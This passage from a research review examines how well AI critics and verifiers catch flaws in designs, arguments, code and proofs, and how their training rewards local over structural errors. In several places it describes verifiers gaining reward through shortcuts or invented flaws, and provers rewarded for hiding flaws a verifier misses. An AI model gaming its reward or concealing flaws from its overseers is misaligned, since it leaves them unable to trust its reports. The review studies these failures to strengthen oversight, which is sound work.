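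The models had to pick the sounder of the two designs, and succeeded only if they picked it when the designs were shown in either order. On 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well. The pairs were difficult because Ebadian and colleagues had removed those that a panel of models found easy.

In many of the failures, the model had noticed the flaw. When a stronger model chose correctly in only one of the two orders, it identified the planted flaw in its explanation more than 86% of the time, yet it preferred the flawed design when the order changed. One model called a design's exclusion of certain failures a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. Models also treated a flawed choice as sound because it was common practice or the proposal described it in detail.

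An overseer usually has one proposal to assess and no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the sound one the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. More reasoning effort improved every model's accuracy at comparing pairs, with diminishing gains.

Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable disagreements. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from human checks that 86% of the planted flaws were real and serious, but only 66% among pairs that three strong models had all failed. In most of the disputed cases, the human reviewer agreed that the change affected the method but did not agree that it clearly made the experiment worse.

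### Rating critiques when nobody knows the answer

In philosophy, experts often disagree about an argument's conclusion as well as its flaws. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, therefore asked people to judge critiques instead of conclusions. They assumed that people who disagree about utilitarianism, for instance, can still agree that a particular objection to it is serious.

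The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
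| Clarity | Can a careful reader tell what it is arguing? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it concentrate on one problem? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality is the degree to which a step is essential to a position. Multiplying it by the strength of a critique estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be 50% likely, a reduction of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 1/2. The product is 1/6, and the probability of Z does fall by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

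The product also avoids a problem with the separate scores, which is that raters can disagree on both while agreeing about how much damage a critique does. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails an important test. The system does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater might say the critique attacks a central claim weakly (1 × 0.1), and another that it establishes a minor claim completely (0.1 × 1). Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product when they score models or settle disagreements between raters.

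A critique must identify a specific flaw to get a high strength score. The objection that the author hasn't justified the position is not enough on its own.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One text in the dataset tries to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
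3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought", but the premise only reports what someone believes. A person who thinks there are no moral obligations at all could accept it. The objection sounds right because a reader looking for moral language line by line would find the word in premise 1 and not in premise 2.

Another critique raises a better objection, which is to premise 2. If the premise covers only Aunt Dahlia's factual beliefs, such as when the train leaves, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it also covers her moral beliefs, it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim even though the premise contains no moral words.

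| Critique and rater | Centrality | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on premise 1, three people | 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Attack on premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack on premise 2, three people | 1 | 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

Claude Opus 4 came close to identifying the mistake. It noted that premise 1 describes what someone believes, but then argued that the premise "smuggles in" moral content because the belief is about what Bertie ought to do, and called this a well-known fallacy. It described premise 2 as a statement about whether beliefs are true, but did not work out what that would imply for a moral belief. Each part of the critique matched something in the text, and the model accepted the objection without working out how the conclusion followed.

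This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. Cooper and colleagues call it fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

### Does more reasoning help?

Cooper and colleagues compared models using pairs of critiques of the same text. If a person rated one critique 0.9 and the other 0.3, a model that ranked them in the wrong order got a penalty of 0.6, and one that rated them equally got 0.3. GPT-5 had the lowest average penalty, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

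Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and the differences were mostly small relative to the margins of error. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to philosophy.

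Another explanation is that the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the models without extended reasoning also wrote out some reasoning first. The comparison therefore shows only that extended reasoning added little, and reasoning may still help in judging arguments. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models in Ebadian and colleagues' study did benefit from more effort, but on a different task, so it isn't clear whether the models or the task made the difference.

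### How far did the raters agree?

When ratings of a critique differed widely, the raters discussed it. Anyone who had overlooked something could add a revised rating, and the original stayed in the dataset. In one test, four people rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments and not because others disagreed.

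Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three did not. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't limit freedom because only other people's active interference can. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how convincing each rater found the comparison. The other two concerned what a text meant and whether its author had already accounted for the objection.

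On a weighted combination of the seven scores, the human raters' ratings before any discussion differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's differed by 0.17. GPT-5 looks fairly close to the human raters, but the comparison favors the people because their own revised ratings went into the average.

The dataset also depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The next most active rater covered 211. Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges, which can correct human mistakes but not those the models share. The raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have disagreed more.

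A model could also score well by recognizing the style of the critiques, without understanding the arguments. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Comparing critiques by the same author, or rewriting them all in one style, would make this shortcut less useful.

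## What does the training of critics reward?

Developers often train critics by reinforcement learning, in which they give each of a model's attempts a numerical reward and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This encourages a critic to report structural flaws only if reporting them raises its reward. Someone usually has to recognize a flaw before they can reward the critic for reporting it, and flaws are easier to recognize when they sit in a single line.

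### Imitating people's critiques

OpenAI's early critics learned by imitation instead. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, the critique was that the summary of a story described a medieval kingdom but should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

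Saunders and colleagues then asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws with help. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' critiques valid in both cases, 71% and 73%, so the help didn't simply lead reviewers to accept bad objections.

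Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which is evidence against the idea that trained critics notice only what is in the text. But omissions are unusually easy to find in a summary, because the critic can compare it with the original passage. Someone reviewing a new proof has no such source to show what it should contain.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can state the flaws it notices. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers from the same model. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed, and the other used a person's rating of how serious the model's written critiques were. On summaries, choosing by the estimates gave better answers, so the model had some information about quality that it didn't include in its critiques. This gap was about the same size in larger models. It also appeared on a logic puzzle,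 but on addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the critiques worked better.

ProReviewer sometimes found a flaw and left it out, but a gap can have other causes. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of someone whose summaries are often flawed without knowing what is wrong with the summary it is judging.

### Bugs planted in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, which reviews code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from planted errors:

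1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and writes a comment explaining it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
5. CriticGPT learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

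This process favours errors that someone can point to. The contractor has to create the bug by editing the code and then explain it, and CriticGPT attaches each of its comments to a quoted passage. A comment on one line can still describe a structural flaw in the whole program, but the training gives little practice in finding such flaws.

McAleese and colleagues had good reason to plant bugs, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better and agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because the rankings were less consistent. The most reliable training signal therefore came from errors that someone had already identified.

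CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But people invented far fewer problems and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT. CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT fell between people alone and CriticGPT alone.

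McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT learned in training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They don't say whether these types were structural, but a critic trained mostly on errors confined to one place could learn to ignore other kinds in the same way. OpenAI says in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that the work focuses on errors that can be pointed out in one place and leaves errors spread across an answer for the future.

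### Catching more bugs by complaining more

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a search. For each piece of code, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques, and the search chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique quotes, and λ is a number the researchers choose.

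Suppose one critique has r = 2 and quotes two passages, while another has r = 1.5 and quotes five. The first scores higher when λ = 0.1, 2.2 to 2.0, but the second scores higher when λ = 0.3, 3.0 to 2.6. Raising λ therefore produces longer critiques that miss fewer bugs and contain more false positives. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training other models.

The bonus for length also favours several narrow objections over one broad one. One objection to the design of a whole program might quote a single passage and earn a bonus of λ, while five objections to separate lines would earn 5λ. The reward model can offset this if contractors ranked the critique of the design much higher.

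### A label for every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of writing a critique. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learns to estimate the probability pₜ that step t is correct, and the score of a solution with T steps is

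p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

This worked well for choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, then picked the highest-scoring solution to each question. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when a model trained only on whether final answers were right did the scoring, and 61.3% when they took the most common answer.

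Labels in PRM800K stop at the first incorrect step, which keeps costs down and makes the comparison with final-answer training fairer. Lightman and colleagues add that when a problem has no easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is equivalent to finding its first mistake. The two are equivalent only if every flawed solution contains an incorrect step.

Suppose the question is whether n² ≥ n for every integer n, and a model gives this solution:

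| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose n ≥ 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n. | Correct |
| 2 | Suppose n ≤ −1. Then n² > 0 > n. | Correct |
| 3 | So yes, n² ≥ n for every integer n. | Depends on the labeller |

A solution can reach the right answer, with every line true, and still never consider n = 0. No step contains that case, so the omission has no label of its own. If step 3 depends on the missing case, a labeller who checks only whether the step is true will still mark it correct. Checking whether it follows from steps 1 and 2 would lead the labeller to mark it incorrect, but even that label doesn't record what is missing.

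Unlike the judges in Ought's experiment, a process reward model has access to the earlier steps, so it could learn to make this comparison. But if it gives steps 1 and 2 a probability of 0.99 each, the solution's score is about 0.98 × p₃, where p₃ is the probability it gives the last step. The gap then lowers the score only if it lowers p₃.

Some labelling rules leave no way to mark the gap. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines steps so that any incorrect step makes the final answer wrong. A right answer then implies that every step is correct, including all three above. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a language model to label steps and tells it to count circular reasoning, a structural flaw, as a bad step. But the model must answer with the number of the earliest bad step, or −1 if there is none, so it can't report that a step is missing.

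Labels that stop at the first mistake can also leave out later errors. In the shortest-curve proof from *AdvancedMathBench*, for example, the fatal error comes after a harmless sign mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a different convention, in which annotators find the first significant error and every later step counts as incorrect. This convention labels the fatal step as incorrect, but gives the same label to any sound step around it.

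### Verdicts on whole proofs

Training on whole proofs avoids the need to assign a flaw to a step. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out its reasoning and then accepts or rejects a proof. If y is the human verdict and ŷ is the model's, the reward is

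R = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can earn this reward by rejecting a proof that omits a case, wherever the omission is. But it earns just as much if it rejects the proof for a bad reason.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained the model on about 3,000 proofs. They tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and, separately, on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer.

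| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were correct | 22.9% | 54.0% |
| Correct proofs accepted | almost 100% | 94.6% |
| Accepted solutions with the right number | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the right number accepted | 67.4% | 17.2% |

The model became much better at rejecting flawed proofs. But on the numerical problems, it rejected most of the solutions with right answers, and 37% of the solutions it accepted had wrong answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it learned to spot presentation faults, such as missing justifications, more than to judge the mathematics. Some of what it learned may still be useful, because a missing justification can be a real structural flaw in a proof.

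Better instructions could produce a similar gain without training. With a stricter prompt, 57.6% of the proofs the untrained model accepted were correct, and training lowered that share to 49.7%.

A verifier rewarded only for its verdict can also earn a good deal of reward by using shortcuts instead of reading the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule that rejected any proof about a triangle and accepted the others only if they contained a row of three hyphens. It was right about 65% of the time on proofs from the same collection as the training data, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry and because one company's stronger models used hyphens to separate sections.

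Running a verifier many times can still help find a good proof among many attempts. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs of a difficult competition problem, used a knockout tournament to choose 16, and had a model judge each one 32 times. This selected a correct proof in half the trials, while a tournament alone never did. They also tried judging proofs step by step and rejecting any proof with a step judged bad. As in earlier experiments, this rule rejected too many correct proofs, and overall accuracy fell.

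### Checking the critic's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reward a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict. Experts gave each training proof a score s of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had fatal errors, severe omissions or didn't address the problem. This scale explicitly includes structural flaws. The verifier writes an analysis and predicts a score s′. The first version of its reward was R_format × R_score, with

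R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. R_score is 1 if the two scores match exactly and falls as the difference between them grows.

With this reward, a verifier can invent a flaw and still earn full marks. Suppose an expert gives the proof that n² ≥ n a score of 0.5 because it omits n = 0. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but its analysis reports an error in the algebra in step 1. R_score is 1 even though the algebra is correct and the analysis never mentions n = 0.

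Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the predicted score. Its rating, R_meta, is between 0 and 1, and the verifier's full reward becomes

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis based entirely on an invented flaw should now earn little or nothing. Average R_meta on proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. These R_meta values came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so the true improvement may be smaller.

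The meta-verifier penalizes invented flaws more directly than missed ones. If a proof has a small algebra error and a small omission, the verifier can report only the algebra error, predict 0.5 and receive full reward. *AdvancedMathBench* addresses this in training by comparing the verifier's analysis with the experts' record of what is wrong. The trained verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on F1, a measure that combines false positives and missed flaws, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. That result reflects both the training and the strict rule for combining readings.

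### Training a model to satisfy the verifier

Shao and colleagues also used their verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The model produces a proof and an assessment of it, and the reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures the quality of the self-assessment. It is again R_score × R_meta, but R_score now compares the model's score for its own proof with the verifier's score.

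| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with sound reasons | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0, with sound reasons | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets more reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it if the verifier has noticed the flaw too, but slightly less if the verifier has missed it. Suppose the verifier overlooks an omitted case and gives the proof a score of 1. A model that also gives its proof a 1, with an analysis the verifier approves, receives the full reward. A model that points out the omission and gives itself 0.5 receives at most 0.88.

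The last two rounds of training used no human labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and repeated meta-verification removed objections that didn't hold up. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no valid objection remained, it counted as correct. When the result was unclear, the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

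Repeating the analysis helps find flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding an omitted case, 64 independent analyses have about a 96% chance of finding it. But if the verifier never detects that kind of omission, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier is trained on the wrong label.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also assessed the final model's best proofs and judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This is good evidence that the training didn't teach the model to leave serious gaps in competition proofs. Research proofs are usually longer and often leave more unstated.

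### Using Lean to label steps

A formal proof checker can supply labels without relying on a verifier's judgment. In *LeanPRM*, a language model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each step with a step in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean while writing, so any mistakes come from the model. The first step that fails in Lean and every step after it count as incorrect. Another model then tries to remove proofs that failed only because of errors in the Lean code.

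Lean doesn't accept a proof with an unproved case, even if every step in it is sound. When training models to write formal proofs, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) therefore gives every step a reward of 1 only if the whole proof succeeds.

The verifier in *LeanPRM* reads only the ordinary-language proof, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. The reward is

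r = 0.7 R_step + 0.3 V,

where V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step = R_c × R_i. R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it rejects any.

Suppose the training data marks step 3 of the proof that n² ≥ n as incorrect. A verifier that accepts all three steps earns 0. One that rejects all three earns 0.3, because its verdict is right but R_c is 0. One that rejects only step 3 earns 1. The formula rewards a verifier for noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't check whether the verifier understood why.

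Training raised the share of test proofs on which a small Qwen model labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K raised it to 60.3%. However, when a stronger model audited 30 steps labelled with each of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to flag sound steps as errors.

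### Does practice on local errors transfer?

None of these studies trained a critic only on local errors and then measured how well it found structural flaws, but there is some evidence about other kinds of transfer. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a human reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's quality. Second reviewers working without critiques rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Training on code therefore helped in other subjects, but the result doesn't show which kinds of flaw the critic found.

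In *LeanPRM*, training on PRM800K, which contains short solutions, barely helped the Qwen model judge full olympiad proofs. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.0% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and it accepted about 79% of the proofs although only 30% were correct. Training on the Lean-labelled proofs raised accuracy to 66.4%. The two datasets differ in length, subject and method of labelling, so we can't attribute the gap in accuracy to the types of flaw they contain. The main results also combine all types of error, so they don't show whether the model improved at finding missing cases.

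For a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model to find local errors and another copy to find structural flaws of equal importance. They would then test both copies on both kinds of flaw and on sound arguments.

Such a test needs long arguments in which experts have recorded exactly what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Recchia and colleagues built them because most research on scalable oversight checks only whether a judge reaches the right verdict, not whether the judge has found the real problem. They also ask whether training on the steps of mathematical solutions helps a model find errors in fields such as medicine and law.

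FindTheFlaws focuses on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so it is less suited to testing whether a critic notices a bad argument for a true claim, such as the proof of n² ≥ n that omits the case n = 0.

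## Does rebuilding the argument first help a reviewer?

Another option besides training reviewers is to set out the argument's structure for them before they judge it. Some methods only mark links between the steps the author wrote, while others add unstated premises or translate the whole argument into a formal language. Any of these methods can misrepresent the argument, so researchers need to test whether the reconstruction is accurate, as well as how it affects the number of flaws reviewers find.

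### Linking each step to its premises

The lightest kind of reconstruction leaves every step as it is. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step of a solution to the earlier steps it depends on, which turns the solution into a dependency graph. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it and contains nothing unnecessary. Let F(s | P) be 1 if a reader can verify step s from the set P, and 0 otherwise. Then P is the set of premises for s if

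F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

Suppose a school is taking 80 pupils and 5 teachers to a museum. A coach has 40 seats and costs £400. Entry costs £5 per pupil and is free for teachers. How much must each pupil pay to cover the cost? A model gives this solution:

| Step | Text | Premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 + 5 = 85 people are going. | Question only | Correct |
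| 2 | 85 ÷ 40 = 2.125, so the school needs 2 coaches. | 1 | Error |
| 3 | The coaches cost 2 × £400 = £800. | 2 | Inherited error |
| 4 | Entry costs 80 × £5 = £400. | Question only | Correct |
| 5 | The trip costs £800 + £400 = £1,200. | 3, 4 | Inherited error |
| 6 | Each pupil pays £1,200 ÷ 80 = £15. | 5 | Inherited error |

The method has three stages:

1. For each step, a model reads the question and the earlier steps, and selects the premises.
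2. The model checks the step on its own for mathematical errors, then checks whether it follows logically from its premises. It doesn't see the other steps.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but depends on a faulty one, the program marks it as an "accumulation error", meaning an inherited error.

Only step 2 contains a mistake of its own, since two coaches would leave five people behind. The calculations in steps 3, 5 and 6 are sound but use a wrong number. Step 4 doesn't depend on step 2, so it is still correct when the number of coaches is corrected to three. That correction raises the price to £20 per pupil. A labelling rule that rejects everything after the first mistake would have wrongly rejected step 4.

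To test the links, Mukherjee and colleagues compared them with labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. They checked 71 of the labeled samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. Llama 3.1 70B identified 96% to 98% of the premises, depending on the set of problems, and GPT-4o identified 90% to 94%. Both models also listed some unnecessary premises. An extra premise does less harm than a missing one because the reviewer can still verify the step.

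The models then classified every step twice, once given all the earlier steps and once given only the premises they had selected. Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 16 percentage points from using premises. The table shows the accuracy of two models on school-level problems that another model had answered wrongly.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
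|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Contains an error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Inherits an error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The largest gain is on inherited errors, which the program labels automatically once the model has found the original mistake. A reviewer deciding whether to reject the solution doesn't need those labels, although they help with repairing it. The gains of 14 and 7 points on steps with their own errors are better evidence that the links help a reviewer.

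They also led to more false positives. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. A much smaller Llama model became less accurate overall on these problems.

Better links would probably not have helped much. Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.9% on the school-level problems with its own premises and 81.5% with the reference ones. The solutions averaged about seven steps, so finding their structure was fairly easy, but judging each step was still hard.

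This method rebuilds an argument's structure to improve local checks. Suppose that teachers also pay £4 each for entry, and the solution, now with three coaches, leaves out this cost. The missing £20 isn't a node in the graph. By the definition above, steps 3 and 4 are no longer sufficient for step 5, so a careful check of step 5 could expose the gap. But the first stage can only select premises from existing steps, and a model that checks only the addition in step 5 will accept that step. Mukherjee and colleagues scored labels on existing steps, so their results don't show how often the method would find an omission.

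### Longer reasoning and missing steps

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, applied the same method of finding premises to much longer reasoning, with 28 to 154 checkable sentences per problem. Their system, ReasonDiag, looks up factual claims on the web and translates each inference into formal logic so a solver can test whether it follows from its premises. They compared it with GPT-5 judging each sentence without these aids.

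On 13 pieces of reasoning, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 alone. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5, and its F1 score was lower (0.39 compared with 0.47). It raises false alarms partly because its solver rejects any inference with an unstated assumption, however harmless, and because it flags a factual claim if sources conflict or it finds none. Chen and colleagues chose these rules to reduce missed errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the premise links.

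The graph did help one user find an unfinished part of an argument. The question was how many times the Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The user noticed a group of steps about possible players that had no connection to the answer. The model had gathered facts about one of them, Roy White, but never made the comparison. The user could see this omission in the graph because the model had started on the case, whereas an argument that never considers n = 1 would leave no disconnected steps to notice.

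Comparing several arguments for the same conclusion could reveal a step missing from one of them. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, use this idea to produce better solutions. A model solves a problem five times, and the system merges the dependency graphs of the five solutions. If one solution leaves out a necessary step, the others can supply it.

The merging rule has a serious drawback for a reviewer. In each solution, a link between two steps gets a weight of up to 1. The system adds up the link's weights across the five solutions, divides by five and deletes the link if the result is below 0.3. A link that appears in only one solution can score no more than 0.2. If only one solution considers n = 1, the system deletes the links to the one case that matters. A reviewer looking for omissions should instead start with the steps that appear in only one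 solution.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether knowing the right final answer helps a model find faulty steps. It made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models. Ma and colleagues found that giving o3 a correct solution and a marking scheme greatly improved its grading. The two studies used different tasks, but a reviewer may gain more from knowing what a sound argument needs than from knowing its conclusion.

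### Adding the unstated premises

A fuller reconstruction includes what the author left unsaid. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, reconstruct the objections that reviewers make to research papers, so that someone can check whether each objection rests on a mistake. Their system works as follows:

1. A model picks out the objection's conclusion and stated reasons.
2. The model reads the paper, lists all the premises, including unstated ones, and translates them into formal logic.
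3. A solver tests whether the premises imply the conclusion. If they don't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again.
4. The model translates the result back into ordinary language and judges whether it matches the original objection. If it doesn't, the model tries again, up to a limit of ten rounds.

Without the feedback in the last two stages, 89.5% of the reconstructions were valid, meaning that the premises implied the conclusion, and people gave them an average of 2.91 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original. With feedback, all of them were valid and the average rating was 4.47. For example, one reviewer had suggested that an alternative method would be interesting to try. The first reconstruction exaggerated this into a claim that the authors should have tried it, and the feedback corrected that.

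Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction is complete. Another reviewer complained that a paper didn't explain whether a model could break down problems unlike its examples, or what made it combine the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction included only the first complaint as a premise, probably because it alone implied the conclusion that the paper lacked insight on key questions. Ryu and colleagues judged this version faithful. But answering the first complaint would refute the whole reconstructed objection and only part of the original.

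To find out whether the premises help, 15 graduate students spent 244 hours judging reviews of 40 papers. The data include 422 objections with supporting reasons and 1,748 premises. GPT-5's agreement with the students on which objections were mistaken had an F1 score of 0.22 when they judged whole objections. The score was 0.48 when they judged the premises and counted an objection as mistaken if any premise was false. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar gains.

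Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because the second rule counts more objections as mistaken and F1 tends to be higher when the category it measures is larger. But a measure of agreement that corrects for chance also rose for GPT-5, from 0.18 to 0.35, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The students also skipped the premises of any reconstruction they rated below 4 for faithfulness. The results therefore show that good reconstructions help a model judge objections as people do, but they don't include the harm from bad ones.

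### Reading the assembled proof

A reviewer can give a good account of each part of an argument without establishing whether the parts fit together. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for writing long proofs that checks this separately. Colosseum first divides a planned proof into sections and records which sections each one may use. A local reviewer compares each finished section with its assigned task and the sections it depends on. Once the proof is complete, a global verifier reads it from beginning to end as a single argument, alongside the original problem.

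The global verifier looks for flaws that can survive the local reviews:

- A section uses an earlier result without meeting its assumptions.
- A definition or symbol changes meaning between sections.
- The proof omits a case.
- The conclusion differs from what the problem asked for.
- A later section treats a claim as proved when a local reviewer had accepted it only conditionally.

The verifier is instructed to keep reading after it finds a fatal gap, so that it also catches later mistakes. If the problem lies between two sections, it has to name both the section that supplies the result and the one that misuses it. The system combines 16 separate reviews and rejects the proof if even one identifies a concrete fatal flaw.

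With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Colosseum solved 54.0% of 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, compared with 30.3% for the model alone. The gain could come from the global verifier, but the system also explores many strategies and revises its proofs, and Lin and colleagues don't compare it with a version that lacks the verifier.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some indication of how well the verifier works. They ran Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then tried two ways of choosing between the resulting proofs. The published percentages imply that exactly one of the two proofs was correct for 137 problems. On these, relying on the Gemini 3.1 Pro run's own verifier selected the correct proof 99 times (72%), where guessing would be right about half the time. Eight fresh critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash selected it 118 times (86%). The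 internal verifier was therefore informative, but it missed faults that another model could detect. An automated grader decided which proofs were correct, and its accuracy of just over 90% was measured on the same proofs that Lin and colleagues used to tune it.

Barkallah and colleagues tested reconstruction more directly, using competition proofs, and found that rewriting the proofs into modules helped. But their comparison doesn't show which kinds of flaw the rewriting exposed.

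### When every dependency is explicit

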